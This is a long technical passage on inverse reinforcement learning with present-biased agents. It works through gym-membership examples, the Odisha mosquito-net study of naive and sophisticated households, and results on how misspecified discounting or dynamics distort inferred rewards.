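where R₀, R₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps. For an exponential agent, asking earlier only makes the answers noisier. For any other discount function, the trade-off between the steps can change, and the answer reflects the preferences of the self who gives it.

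The calculations for the gym agent in the rest of this section are original. They use η = 1, d(t) = 1/(1 + t) unless k is unknown, and a reward of 0 for going home. The true reward is −1 for buying, −16 for exercising and 30 for enjoying the benefits, and the alternative is 1, −1 and 0. The naive agent behaved the same way under both rewards. Suppose the analyst asks the agent at the start to compare buying and exercising with buying and going home. Under the true reward, the two plans are worth 1 and −1, so the agent prefers exercising 88% of the time. Under the alternative, they are worth 0.5 and 1, so it prefers exercising only 38% of the time.

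The analyst can go further and solve for the reward. If exercising has a reward of x and enjoying the benefits a reward of e, the choices at the gym and the comparison at the start give

x + e/2 = −1

x/2 + e/3 = 2

The only solution is x = −16 and e = 30. The comparisons at the start would not be enough alone, because they also fit rewards of −1, 4 and 0, which earlier reproduced the behaviour of a resolute agent. The naive agent's reward is identifiable because the agent is inconsistent. The second equation would not help with an exponential agent, whose preference at the start is just γ times its preference at the gym.

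This works only if the analyst knows the discount function and the agent's answers are as noisy as its actions. If the analyst already knows the choice probabilities at the gym, only 100 independent comparisons give a standard error of about 3.7 for e, easily small enough to exclude the alternative's value of 0.

If the analyst knows only that d(t) = 1/(1 + kt), each k again has its own solution. A further comparison, made one step before the agent can buy, would distinguish between the values of k. The agent would prefer exercising 94% of the time if k is 0.5, 90% if k is 1 and 86% if k is 2. Because these percentages are close, telling them apart would take a few hundred answers.

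An analyst who ignores when the comparisons were made will misread an agent whose preferences change as the choice approaches. Baur and colleagues use one reward and one exponential discount factor for both demonstrations and comparisons. Such a model cannot fit an agent that usually prefers, when asked in advance, to exercise later, but usually goes home when the time comes. Fitting it would mean treating part of the conflict as noise, and the resulting reward would match neither the agent's earlier preference nor its later choice.

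### Stated plans and offers to bind oneself

The analyst can ask an agent what it would prefer to do or what it expects to do. The answer to the second question reveals the naive agent's plan, which the analyst previously had to guess. The analyst can also offer the agent a binding contract at the start, under which it buys the membership and then has to exercise. The table compares these three sources of evidence, leaving out noise. The sophisticated agent's alternative reward has −1 for buying instead of 1, because it would otherwise buy a membership.

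| Agent and reward | Value at the start of exercising and of going home, after buying | Expects to exercise after buying? | Value of the contract and of the best other option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, true reward | 1 and −1 | Yes | 1 and 1 |
| Naive, alternative | 0.5 and 1 | No | 0.5 and 1 |
| Sophisticated, true reward | 1 and −1 | No | 1 and 0 |
| Sophisticated, alternative | −1.5 and −1 | No | −1.5 and 0 |

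If an agent says it will exercise and then goes home, this suggests that it is naive and has the true reward. An agent that says it will go home could be any of the other three. For a partially naive agent, a plan to exercise gives only a lower bound on the agent's expected present bias β̂, which was about 0.53 in the earlier quasi-hyperbolic example.

The sophisticated agent with the true reward would give up as much as 1 unit of reward to get the contract. Both agents with an alternative reward would avoid it. The naive agent with the true reward is indifferent because it expects to exercise anyway, so it has no reason to give up any reward for the contract, even though it is the agent that would waste its money without one.

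For the sophisticated agent, the amount it would pay gives the analyst the same equation as a comparison in advance, x/2 + e/3 = 2. To get this equation from a naive agent too, the analyst could offer two contracts, one that requires exercising and one that requires going home. Choosing between them is a comparison in advance with real consequences, and the agent's beliefs about its own self-control don't affect the choice.

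Heidhues and Strack point out that, within the quasi-hyperbolic model, anyone willing to pay to remove options or penalise their own later choices must be time-inconsistent. They add that contracts whose payoff depends on the person's later behaviour can reveal naivety. For example, a naive gym agent would overvalue a promise of money for exercising. But such a contract also makes exercising more attractive, so the analyst has to allow for its effect on the behaviour being predicted.

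Whether people accept or refuse commitment is weaker evidence than the table suggests. A noisy naive agent choosing between the contract and an ordinary membership would take the contract half the time, because it is indifferent. Refusals can also mislead. Suppose the sophisticated agent might fall ill, and that at the start it values being forced to exercise while ill at 10 less than going home. If the chance of illness is above one in twelve, this agent refuses the contract, although it knows that it will otherwise never exercise. Strack and Taubinsky note that noise can produce false positives and that uncertainty makes people want to stay flexible.

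### Changes of plan that reflect new information

The calculation of the gym rewards assumed that the agent changed its mind because its discount weights changed. But the agent may also have learned something between the start and the gym. Strack and Taubinsky ask when a change of plan could not have come from a time-consistent person who learned something new and understood the odds in advance. They assume ideal data, in which the analyst knows how the person ranks the options in advance and the exact probability of every later ranking.

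The data usually rule out time consistency only when the person prefers one option in advance and then always prefers a particular other option later. This result requires a complete advance ranking of options along a single dimension, such as how much work to do now. The person must also have one favourite and like options less the further they are from it. Options without a natural order allow some further tests, but these can't rule out time consistency either if every option is sometimes the person's favourite on the day. A Boltzmann-rational agent always meets this condition, so its changes of plan never rule out time consistency unless the analyst also assumes something about the distribution of its private shocks.

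A time-consistent person can behave like the gym agent. Suppose this person feels energetic on 27% of days, when exercising is worth 10 more than going home. On the other 73% it is worth 1 less. In advance, exercising is worth 0.27 × 10 − 0.73 × 1, or about 2 more on average, just as it was for the gym agent. On the day, this person, like the gym agent, goes home 73% of the time. The earlier calculation gave a different explanation because it assumed Gumbel shocks, which affect both options in the same way on average.

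The contract would distinguish some of these people. The time-consistent person would refuse it, because choosing freely on the day is worth 2.7 and being forced to exercise is worth only about 2. The sophisticated gym agent would accept it. But Strack and Taubinsky show that adding data on who accepts commitment still does not determine the size of β.

Measuring β requires something whose value to the person stays the same between the advance choice and the day itself. In one of their examples, a person would pay $1 in advance to get a healthy snack instead of an unhealthy one. On the day, there is an 80% chance that they would pay $1 to get the unhealthy snack instead, and a 20% chance that they would pay $5 to get the healthy one. They pay with money they would receive later, so the payment is never immediate. The healthy snack is then worth only $0.20 more on average. New information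 cannot explain the drop from $1, because a time-consistent person's price in advance would equal their average price on the day.

The same reasoning gives a number for present bias. If β is 0.75 and the pay always arrives later, a person will ask for a third more, on average, to do unpleasant work immediately than to do it next week. This method has four requirements:

- The value of money doesn't depend on which option the person gets.
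- Some amount of money can make up for any difference between the options.
- Mood and other news don't change the value of the money.
- The analyst knows how that value grows with the amount.

If news can also change the value of the thing used for payment, the analyst can identify only a range for β. Strack and Taubinsky calculate this range for an experiment in which people divided work between two dates. Even after they dropped the most extreme 20% of the individual estimates, the data were consistent with any β from 0.66 to 1.12.

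Changing circumstances seem to matter a lot. In a study of food choices that measured people's changes of plan twice, stable differences between people explained only 4% to 11% of the variation. Strack and Taubinsky still see some value in such data. Most published studies find that people switch towards immediate pleasures, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. Such data can reasonably raise an analyst's probability that people are present-biased, but they do not measure how strong the bias is.

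### What the timing of a task adds

Heidhues and Strack's result, described earlier, implies that completion times before a single deadline do not reveal β, even though present-biased people are known for leaving things to the last minute. They also show that even a sophisticated, present-biased person never wants an earlier deadline if each day's net benefit is an independent draw from the same distribution. Each extra day is another chance of a convenient moment, and this outweighs the risk of procrastination, so refusing an earlier deadline is not evidence of self-control.

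In *A Note on the Identification of Present Bias and Forgetting*, Heffetz, O'Donoghue and Schneider (2023) study tasks with several deadlines, such as parking fines that increase if the driver does not pay. The earlier proof doesn't cover these tasks, because people become less likely to pay just after each deadline passes. In one numerical example, the fine goes up by 20 after days 20, 40 and 60. A person with β = 1, whose cost of effort varies from 0 to about 1,500, behaves almost exactly like one with β = 0.8 and costs up to about 1,100. Enough data would separate these two people in principle, but Heffetz and colleagues doubt that any realistic amount would. The example is not a proof, but the difficulty arises even though the example assumes a simple shape for the costs, which makes the analyst's job easier.

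Asking people about the value of waiting can help. For a tax return, the analyst could ask every day how much the person would pay for someone else to file it immediately. The value of waiting should fall quickly as the deadline approaches if people wait because a better day may come, and more slowly if they wait because they are present-biased. Heidhues and Strack derive exactly which pairs of β and δ fit such answers, for a sophisticated person who values money linearly.

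In their example, the person is patient and consistent, with β = δ = 1. Five days of perfect data are compatible with any β from 0.82 to 1.28, even if the analyst knows that δ is 1. With twenty days of data, an analyst who knows δ can estimate β closely, but one who does not know δ still cannot rule out a β of 0.84.

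## A field study that combined choices with stated beliefs

The gym calculations assumed an agent that knows the true transition probabilities and answers questions with a known amount of noise. Mahajan, Michel and Tarozzi (2025), in *Identification of Time-Inconsistent Models*, used similar kinds of evidence from real households in Odisha, India, that were deciding whether to buy mosquito nets. They combined the households' choices with their survey answers about the risk of malaria and about earlier and later payments. From these they estimated how many households were time-consistent, naive or sophisticated, and how present-biased the naive and sophisticated households were.

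### The nets, the contracts and the questions

Odisha had the worst malaria of any Indian state. In spring 2007, a survey team visited clients of a local microlender. About 11% of household members tested positive for malaria, and only 3% had slept under an insecticide-treated net the night before.

That autumn, after a short information campaign in each village, the lender offered treated nets on credit. The insecticide needed renewing about every six months, so buyers had two later decisions to make about re-treatment. They could choose between two contracts:

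| | Standard contract | Commitment contract |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a single net, on credit | Rs 173 | Rs 203 |
| Price of each re-treatment | Rs 15, in cash | Included |
| Households that bought | 141 | 146 |
| Nets re-treated after 6 months | 36% | 92% |
| Nets re-treated after 12 months | 19% | 84% |

The commitment contract cost Rs 30 more, the price of two re-treatments, so it saved no money. A day of farm work paid about Rs 50. Of the 566 households in the final sample, 279 bought no net under either contract.

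Before the sale, respondents held up between zero and ten fingers to show how likely an adult was to catch malaria within a year with no net, with an untreated net and with a treated net. They also gave a range for their income in the coming year and the chance that it would fall in the lower half. About three-quarters thought malaria was certain without a net, or that a treated net would rule it out. Most households therefore believed that nets work and knew that malaria is expensive, so present bias is a natural explanation for not buying a net.

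The other questions offered a choice between Rs 10 at one date and the same or a larger sum later. Respondents made a hyperbolic reversal if they preferred Rs 10 in one month to Rs 16 in four months, but preferred Rs 16 in seven months to Rs 10 in four months. A quarter of respondents made at least one such reversal. Mahajan and colleagues treated these reversals as a noisy signal of a household's type.

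### From beliefs to discount factors

The theory has three periods and uses stated beliefs as the excluded variable. Two households in the same circumstances get the same present reward from re-treating a net, but the one that expects more protection expects a larger benefit later. As before, the analyst works backwards from the last period.

In period three, the log-odds of each action give its utility relative to a reference action. The analyst must already know the utility of the reference action in every state. This requirement matters a great deal here because the analyst cannot infer from choices about nets how bad it is to have malaria.

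In period two, differences in beliefs reveal βδ. For example, suppose that being healthy in period three is worth 4 more than being ill, on a scale where the private shocks have unit size. One household thinks re-treatment cuts the risk of malaria by 50 percentage points, so it expects to gain 2. Another expects a cut of 20 points and a gain of 0.8. If the first household's log-odds of re-treating are 0.6 higher, then

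βδ = 0.6 / (2 − 0.8) = 0.5

The present reward from re-treating is the same for both households, so it cancels out. Once the analyst knows βδ, the rest of the log-odds gives that reward. For a time-consistent household, β is 1, so βδ equals δ.

In period one, the agent values each period-two state at

V₂ = A(w) + δB(w)

Here A is the utility the agent expects in period two and B is the value it expects from period three. Both depend on what it thinks it will choose in period two, and therefore on w, the weight it expects its later self to give to period three. A sophisticated agent knows that w is βδ, and by now the analyst knows βδ too. Comparing households with different beliefs again removes the present reward and leaves

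ΔL = βδ(ΔA + δΔB)

where ΔL is the difference in their log-odds, and ΔA and ΔB are the differences in what the action leads them to expect. The only unknown is δ, and dividing βδ by δ gives β. Abbring and colleagues separate β from δ in the same way, but they assume that people know the true transition probabilities, so they don't need to ask about beliefs.

### What remains open for naive agents

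A naive agent expects its later self to use the weight δ, so w is unknown. Changing δ changes both the plan the agent expects to follow and the value it places on that plan, so the equation is no longer linear and several values of δ may solve it.

An original example shows how this can happen. Suppose βδ is 0.45. In one period-two state, the agent has a single option, which gives nothing now and 1 in period three. In another, it can do nothing or give up 3.9 now to get 4 in period three. A naive agent with β = 0.9 and δ = 0.5 values the first state 0.36 more than the second, and so does one with β = 0.51 and δ = 0.88. A higher δ makes the certain benefit in the first state more valuable, but it also makes the agent more confident that it will make this trade in the second. The two agents behave identically in every period.

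Mahajan and colleagues describe exactly which pairs of β and δ remain possible. They assume that differences in beliefs change the transition probabilities enough for the analyst to recover how the agent values each period-two state, up to a constant. Any δ between βδ and 1 that reproduces all these state values remains possible, with β equal to the product βδ divided by that δ. More states add more equations, which may rule out some candidates.

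The set shrinks to one point if the prospects for period three are better from one state than from another, whatever δ the agent uses. The journal article calls this condition untestable, but the analyst can calculate every term in the condition from quantities already recovered.

A simpler remedy is to assume that naive agents have the same δ as one of the other groups and divide the naive agents' βδ by that δ to get β. This only works if the other group exists and its δ is known, and it assumes that the groups differ in self-control but not in long-run patience.

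Partially naive agents also have an unknown expected present bias, β̂. Their choices in periods two and three depend on β and not on β̂, so only their period-one choices provide information about β̂. Mahajan and colleagues prove that the data are consistent with a set of combinations of β, β̂ and δ. They add that knowing δ would identify the other two. This is clearly true of β, but finding β̂ still requires solving a nonlinear equation that could have more than one solution.

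### Using noisy answers to find the mix of types

So far we have assumed that the analyst knows each household's type. In the study, the analyst cannot observe the types, and the survey answers indicate them only roughly.

The first evidence about household types comes from repeated choices. The model assumes that shocks are independent from one period to the next, so if all households in the same state were of the same type, a household's choice in one period would not help predict its choice in the next once the analyst knew its new state. Any correlation that remains after accounting for the new state implies a mixture of types. The rank of a matrix of joint choice probabilities gives the minimum number of types.

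The survey answers then help to separate the types. Mahajan and colleagues assume that households with and without reversals contain the same types in different proportions, and that a household's answers don't help predict its choices once its type is known. Let P₀ and P₁ be the matrices of joint choice probabilities for households without and with reversals. The eigenvalues of P₀⁻¹P₁ are the ratios of each type's share among households with reversals to its share among those without, and the eigenvectors show how each type behaves.

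If reversals were unrelated to type, P₀ and P₁ would be equal and every eigenvalue would be 1, so the comparison would reveal nothing. Reversals can be a noisy signal of type, but they must change the proportions enough to measure.

The analyst still has to work out which type is which. In theory, one can do this by calculating δ for each type as if its members correctly predicted their own choices. The calculated δ is the same in every state for time-consistent and sophisticated agents, but it varies across states for naive ones. The sample was too small for this method, so Mahajan and colleagues instead assumed an order for the three ratios.

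### The estimates

The preferred model classifies 36% of households as time-consistent, 48% as naive and 16% as sophisticated. All three groups share a δ of about 1.00 per six-month period. The estimated β is 0.06 for naive households (standard error 0.06) and 0.16 for sophisticated ones (standard error 0.07). At a β of 0.06, a household would refuse to spend Rs 10 now to save Rs 100 later. Mahajan and colleagues compare these estimates with those from other studies, all of which found weaker present bias, including an average β of about 0.37 for hypertension care in rural Punjab and 0.55 for gym attendance in an American city.

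To calculate the cost of present bias, Mahajan and colleagues set β to 1 for everyone, the long-run criterion described earlier, and compared the resulting purchases and re-treatments with those in the fitted model. If the households' stated beliefs are right, present bias adds a median of Rs 812 to the cost of malaria over the study period, about four times the price of a net. Using evidence from medical trials instead lowers the figure to Rs 488, about two and a half times the price. Multiplying the Rs 812 by β reduces it to Rs 47 for a naive household and Rs 126 for a sophisticated one, both less than the price of a net. The model therefore predicts that small subsidies would have little effect. Halving the price of re-treatment would reduce the number of households without a new net by only 0.2%.

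The commitment contract did not attract sophisticated households in particular. Mahajan and colleagues report that naive households were slightly more likely to choose it, but their published shares do not establish this. Among households without reversals, naive ones are 48.0% of the total and 25.0% of commitment buyers, a ratio of 0.52. For sophisticated households the figures are 16.0% and 8.6%, a ratio of 0.54. Among households with reversals, the ratios are 0.52 for naive households and 0.51 for sophisticated ones. It is safer to conclude that choosing this contract is almost no evidence of a household's type.

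A naive household, like the naive gym agent, has little reason to prefer either contract. A sophisticated household sees the advantage of paying in advance, but a β of 0.16 makes that advantage small. Abbring and colleagues had suggested that people's willingness to restrict their later choices might be a more promising way to identify present bias. The Odisha results suggest that this approach works poorly when the bias is severe.

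### How much depends on the model

The estimates change drastically when the model does:

| Version of the model | δ | β, naive | β, sophisticated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| Same β for both groups | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Separate δ for time-consistent households | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| No differences in taste between households | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Types read directly from survey answers and contracts | 0.08 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
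| Everyone time-consistent | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |

The difference between the two preferred estimates of β is about as large as its standard error, and it changes sign in the third row. Requiring the two estimates to be equal hardly worsens the fit. The study therefore provides no good evidence that naive households are more present-biased than sophisticated ones.

Differences in taste have a large effect in the preferred model. Time-consistent households get an estimated 2.2 more utility from having or re-treating a net than other households do, apart from any effect on their health. That difference alone multiplies their odds of choosing one by about nine. The model therefore attributes low demand partly to present bias and partly to a dislike of nets, two explanations that behaviour alone cannot separate.

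The proportions of the three types are also less certain than they look. To keep the number of parameters small, Mahajan and colleagues used a formula from population genetics that sets the shares at ψ² for time-consistent households, 2ψ(1 − ψ) for naive ones and (1 − ψ)² for sophisticated ones. Under this formula, the naive share cannot exceed one half. If a third of households are time-consistent, the formula makes 49% naive and 18% sophisticated, regardless of the data.

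The published 95% interval for the time-consistent share is only 34% to 37%. Simulations of a simpler model in the working-paper version (Mahajan, Michel and Tarozzi 2020, revised December 2025) suggest much less precision. With 600 households, the estimates of this share had a standard deviation of 12 percentage points.

Another set of simulations used only time-consistent households with a δ of 0.46. The three-type model, fitted to 600 of them, classified just 52% as time-consistent on average and misclassified the rest as present-biased. But its average estimates of β were 0.79 and 0.60, far above 0.06. Mahajan and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence that the strong present bias in Odisha was not an artifact of their model.

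### Testing the assumptions about the data

Beliefs about malaria must not affect present utility. This condition fails if a household that trusts its net sleeps better, because that comfort is an immediate reward. It also fails if people who dislike nets tell themselves that nets don't work. Because the survey took place before the sale, owning one of the new nets cannot have changed the answers. But the information campaign came between the survey and the sale, and the model assumes that beliefs stayed the same.

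Errors in the stated beliefs are probably a bigger problem. The method gives a low estimate of βδ when people who state different beliefs behave alike, but this will also happen if their answers are poor measures of what they believe. That may well be the case here, since people answered using ten fingers and mostly chose 0, 5 or 10. In the working paper's regressions, Mahajan and colleagues find no significant link between beliefs about nets and buying one, though households that expected more from re-treatment were more likely to do it the second time. They interpret the lack of a link as a sign of impatience, but measurement error could explain it equally well and would make β look too low.

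The analyst must also supply the cost of malaria. In the three-period theory, nothing follows period three, but the households' last decision was about protection for the following six months. Mahajan and colleagues therefore added a fourth period and set its utility using a cost of Rs 386 per case, the median that respondents reported. They call this cautious, since higher costs would imply even lower values of β. The size of the private shocks relative to a rupee is also assumed rather than estimated. If the shocks are larger than assumed, people will respond less to their beliefs, and the analyst will again mistake the weaker response for present bias.

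The survey signal has more serious problems. All the payments were at least a month away, to keep distrust of the lender from affecting the answers. In a quasi-hyperbolic model, β then multiplies both options and cannot cause a reversal. The answers also show no hyperbolic pattern overall. The shares of people choosing the earlier Rs 10 over a later Rs 10, 12, 14 and 16 were 84%, 71%, 65% and 60% when the choice was between one and four months, and 84%, 74%, 65% and 57% when it was between four and seven. Both sets of shares add up to the same total, so reversals in the opposite direction must have been about as common as hyperbolic ones, which is what random errors would produce.

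Yet among households with the standard contract, those with a reversal were 30 percentage points less likely to re-treat their nets the first time, after controlling for beliefs, income and other characteristics. The model cannot explain this gap, because it assumes that reversals matter only through type, and it estimates that 67.5% of standard-contract buyers without reversals are time-consistent, compared with 67.4% of those with them. That difference could change the predicted re-treatment rate by only a fraction of a percentage point. Either the survey answers reflect something else that affects re-treatment, such as numeracy or a shortage of cash, or the estimated shares are wrong.

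The model also requires a known distribution for the private shocks. Abbring and colleagues point out that, in models of this kind, the choice of distribution cannot be tested with data on choices and states. Heidhues and Strack, writing about the timing of tasks, see no convincing economic reason in most settings for the assumptions about a distribution's shape that identify β. The assumption that shocks are independent over time is also doubtful here, because a household that is short of cash in spring may still be short in autumn, and the standard contract required cash for each re-treatment. The model would misclassify such a household as present-biased.

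The assumption that all households share one δ seems the least troublesome in practice. When Mahajan and colleagues estimated one δ for time-consistent households and another for the rest, both were 0.99. They still assumed that naive and sophisticated households share a δ, which can't be checked with the survey data without the stronger conditions described above.

### What an IRL researcher could use

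The easiest part of the study to copy is asking people what they expect their actions to lead to. Most IRL methods assume that the agent knows the true transition probabilities, so they attribute choices based on false beliefs to the agent's preferences. A household that thinks bed nets are useless would look like one that doesn't mind malaria. Stated beliefs can correct this error even if the analyst isn't trying to measure discounting.

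A researcher who controls the environment could improve on the Odisha design by randomly varying what people are told about an action's effects. Beliefs would then differ for reasons unrelated to taste, although they could still affect present comfort. The researcher could also vary the later reward in known amounts, rather than guess the value of something like avoiding malaria.

The approach becomes impractical in large environments because a full set of beliefs requires a probability for every combination of state, action and next state. With 100 states and four actions, that is 40,000 probabilities. Even in Odisha, Mahajan and colleagues kept the survey short by not asking how the risk of malaria depends on a household's current situation. In a large environment, a researcher would have to ask about a few important consequences and model the rest.

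The method for finding the mix of types is less useful to an assistant that serves one person, because the method needs data from many people and estimates how common each type is, not which type a given person is. Knowing that a household bought a net raises the probability that it is time-consistent from 36% to 67%, so advice suited to a time-consistent household would still have a one-in-three chance of being wrong for it.

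## When the added assumptions or data are wrong

In Odisha, badly measured beliefs could have passed for present bias, and more data of the same kind would not have exposed the mistake. This problem differs from ambiguity, in which several rewards fit even though the analyst has the right behavioural model. Here the model itself is false, which is called misspecification. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe it with two functions. The agent's true behavioural model g turns its reward R* into a policy, but the analyst assumes a model f and looks for a reward R_h that satisfies

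f(R_h) = g(R*)

If f and g differ, R_h can fit perfectly and still be wrong.

The gym agent provides an example. (The gym and student calculations in this section are original and again use η = 1.) The agent is naive, with k = 1 and true rewards of −1 for buying, −16 for exercising and 30 for the benefits, so it buys 73% of the time and exercises on 27% of visits. Suppose the analyst assumes a Boltzmann-rational agent with γ = 0.95. The alternative rewards of 1, −1 and 0 then fit exactly, and so do all their shaped versions. Those versions agree about the value of one plan compared with another, so ambiguity does no harm here. But they are all wrong about which plan is best:

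| Plan | Value under the true reward, γ = 0.95 | Value under the fitted reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |
| Buy, then go home | −1 | 1 |
| Buy, then exercise | 10.9 | 0.05 |

Adding a true fact can leave a wrong reward as the only one that fits. If the analyst learns that exercising has a reward of −16, the benefits must be worth 15/0.95, or about 15.8, and buying must be worth 1. The resulting advice is still to buy a membership and not exercise.

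*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* points out that if people don't behave as the entropy-regularised model assumes, an anchor still selects one well-defined reward, but it may not be theirs.

### Fitting the wrong model when the price is known

Now suppose the analyst knows the price of buying, −1, instead of the cost of exercise. Let x be the reward for exercising and e the reward for the benefits. The choices at the gym imply that x + γe = −1, so an exponential agent would plan to go home. The model therefore predicts that it buys only 27% of the time, rather than the observed 73%, so knowing the price rules out exponential discounting.

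The entropy-regularised model adds some value for having a choice at the gym, but this raises the predicted rate to only 33%. Treating η as unknown doesn't fix the model either, because the rate stays below 58% even when the fee hardly matters to the agent.

The analyst now knows that at least one assumption is false, but software that maximises the likelihood will still return a reward. With γ = 0.95, the best fit makes exercising worth about 0.72 at the gym. It predicts that the agent buys a membership 42% of the time and exercises on 67% of visits, when in fact the agent usually skips the workout. It also makes a membership worth −0.32, so an assistant using this fit would advise against joining, even though joining and exercising is worth 10.9 under the true reward.

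### What the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate call an assumed behavioural model f robust to the actual model g if every reward that fits g's behaviour under f is equivalent to the true reward. They also require that f recover an equivalent reward when it is correct, and that f be able to produce any policy g produces. Two rewards are equivalent under their weaker standard if they have the same optimal policies, and under their stricter standard if they give the same ranking of all policies. The rankings are the same exactly when the rewards differ only by potential shaping, S'-redistribution and positive rescaling.

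| Assumed model | Errors that leave the optimal policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None; it can fail even when correct |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any noise that leaves the best actions the most likely | A wrong η |
| Entropy-regularised | No simple description | A wrong η |

The result for Boltzmann-rational agents is fairly reassuring, because people's mistakes are unlikely to follow the Boltzmann formula exactly and an analyst who only wants to know the best action doesn't need them to.

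The same theorem implies that inference can fail for naive agents, because its condition is necessary as well as sufficient. The gym agent usually goes home from the gym, whereas a planner with γ = 0.95 and the same reward would exercise. The agent's most likely action therefore differs from the planner's best action, so an analyst who assumes exponential discounting is not guaranteed to find the right optimal policy.

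### Small errors in the discount factor or the dynamics

Both standards treat a slightly wrong reward and a disastrous one alike. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, therefore measure the size of the error with STARC distance. This is half the distance between two rewards after each has been replaced with the smallest reward that shaping and S'-redistribution can reach, then rescaled to length 1. A distance of 0 means that the rewards rank all policies the same way, 1 means that they rank them in opposite ways, and unrelated rewards are about 0.71 apart. A reward under which all policies are equally good is 0.5 away from any reward under which they are not. The distance also puts an upper limit on how much an agent can lose by optimising one reward when the other is correct. In the gym, the true reward and the exponential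 fit are 0.91 apart.

The main theorems show that for almost any behavioural model with exponential discounting, any error in the discount factor, however small, can lead to a distance of at least 0.5. The same is true of errors in the transition probabilities. The result about discounting holds in every environment except those where actions don't affect the next state.

These results come from combining misspecification with ambiguity. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two rewards that behaviour cannot distinguish under one discount factor can be as much as 1 apart under another. When two candidates are 1 apart, at least one of them must be 0.5 or more from the true reward.

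The student with the exam has a γ of 0.9, but an analyst might assume 0.89. If the analyst knows that the exam is worth 10 and the film 8, the inferred reward for working is 0.1 instead of 0, which is a trivial error. If the analyst doesn't know what the exam is worth, the Prepared state can have any potential φ, which makes the exam worth 10 − φ and working 0.1 + 0.89φ. When the assistant plans with the correct γ of 0.9, the total value of working is 9.1 − 0.01φ, which falls below the film's 8 once φ passes 110. The assistant would therefore wrongly recommend the film only if the analyst believed that the student gets more than 98 from an evening's work and less than −100 from the exam. An analyst who used 0.89 for both inference and planning would still find the right plan in this environment, because the two errors cancel.

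Skalse and Abate illustrate a change in dynamics with an agent on a grid whose edges wrap around. On slippery ground, an agent that steps right moves right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. One reward function might give 1 for each of these moves, and another might give −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1, so they produce the same behaviour. If the ground is not slippery, stepping right always moves the agent straight right, which earns 1 under the first function and −1 under the second. This example needs rewards that depend on where the agent lands, but the cancelled exam example showed that shaping alone can also mislead an analyst when the dynamics change.

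A third theorem concerns small errors in the observed policy, such as sampling error. For any continuous behavioural model, these errors can produce STARC distances arbitrarily close to 1. A nearly indifferent agent acts almost at random, and so does one with the opposite preferences, so a tiny error can make one look like the other. STARC distance overstates the harm in this case because it ignores the scale of the rewards. The agent loses very little if its preferences are inferred backwards, but the distance is still close to 1.

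All these theorems describe the worst case over a large set of rewards. Skalse and Abate say that restricting the set may avoid some of the negative results. For instance, if only one transition has a nonzero reward, a wrong discount factor does no harm, because discounting no longer affects which policies are optimal. The student's anchor also helped by excluding extreme rewards. But the restriction has to be correct. Even then it may not be enough, since in the gym example a true anchor did not correct for a badly wrong discount function.

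### Errors in a discount function that is not exponential

The theorems about a wrong discount factor assume a model that potential shaping leaves unchanged, which in practice means exponential discounting. Both 2024 papers suggest hyperbolic discounting for future work. Skalse and Abate's 2025 paper on non-exponential agents still leaves open the case where the analyst assumes the wrong discount function.

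Suppose the analyst assumes a naive or sophisticated agent with discount function d₁, but the real agent, also naive or sophisticated, has discount function d₂, and the two functions differ at a delay of one step. In an episodic environment with a controllable state, some reward fits the observed behaviour under d₁. By their Theorem 9, another reward fits equally well but predicts different behaviour under d₂. At least one of the two rewards must therefore mispredict the real agent's behaviour, so here too a perfect fit does not guarantee correct predictions.

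This argument doesn't establish how large the error is. Measuring it would first require a replacement for STARC distance. STARC distance compares rankings of policies under a single exponential discount function, but an agent whose preferences shift over time has a different ranking at each step.

The gym example suggests that some errors are much worse than others. When the analyst knew the fee, using a wrong value of k mostly did not change the advice, but assuming exponential discounting reversed it.

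### When irrational behaviour reveals more

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that irrational agents can be easier to learn from than rational ones when the learner has the right model of their bias. They simulated agents with various biases, such as short-sightedness and optimism, and gave a Bayesian learner the correct model of each. In 20 random environments, every type of bias except a distorted perception of gains and losses had some strength at which the learner, given enough data, did better than it did with a perfectly rational agent.

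Biased behaviour can help identify the reward because it may vary more with the reward. Suppose the benefits of exercise are worth either 30 or 40. At the gym, an exponential agent with γ = 0.95 exercises on practically every visit either way. The naive agent exercises on 27% of visits if the benefits are worth 30 and on 98% if they are worth 40, so the analyst could tell which value is right after a few visits. Chan and colleagues prove that in some environments the reward can be identified exactly from some irrational agent's policy, even though a rational agent's policy gives no information about it.

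They found the same effect in a driving simulation with four possible rewards, where the planning horizon is how many steps ahead the driver looks. Log loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the learner ends up assigning to the true reward. A learner that ignored the behaviour would score log 4, or about 1.386.

| Planning horizon | Log loss |
|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.690 |
| 5 steps | 0.824 |
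| 7 steps | 1.383 |

Drivers with the longest horizon merged between two cars whatever their reward, so the learner could infer almost nothing about the reward from their behaviour. With a shorter horizon, drivers who cared a lot about speed went off the road to overtake. At the shortest horizon, the typical probability that the learner assigned to the true reward rose from 25% to about 50%.

These methods require the right model of the agent. When the learner treated biased agents as Boltzmann-rational, its inferences could be worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior.

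The gym agent shows how badly this can fail. Suppose the analyst gives equal probability to the true reward and to one that assigns −1 to buying a membership, −1 to exercising and 0 to the benefits. On one occasion, the agent then buys a membership and goes home.

| Assumed model | Probability of the true reward afterwards |
|---|---|
| Naive, k = 1 (correct) | 73% |
| Naive, k = 2 | 68% |
| Naive, k = 0.5 | 8% |
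| Exponential, γ = 0.95 | 0.002% |

An agent that discounts exponentially and has the true reward would almost never leave the gym without exercising, so the analyst takes a single lapse as overwhelming evidence that the person doesn't value fitness. More data would make the analyst even more confident in this conclusion.

Chan and colleagues found that assuming the right type of bias with the wrong strength was often much better than assuming Boltzmann-rationality. The table shows the same pattern, though 8% is still worse than the 50% the analyst started with. In this example, overestimating present bias is safer than underestimating it.

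This result is more hopeful than Skalse and Abate's worst case, largely because the learner had far fewer rewards to consider. In the random environments, only three states had rewards, each with four possible values, so there were 64 candidate reward functions. These exclude nearly all the shaped rewards that the negative theorems rely on.

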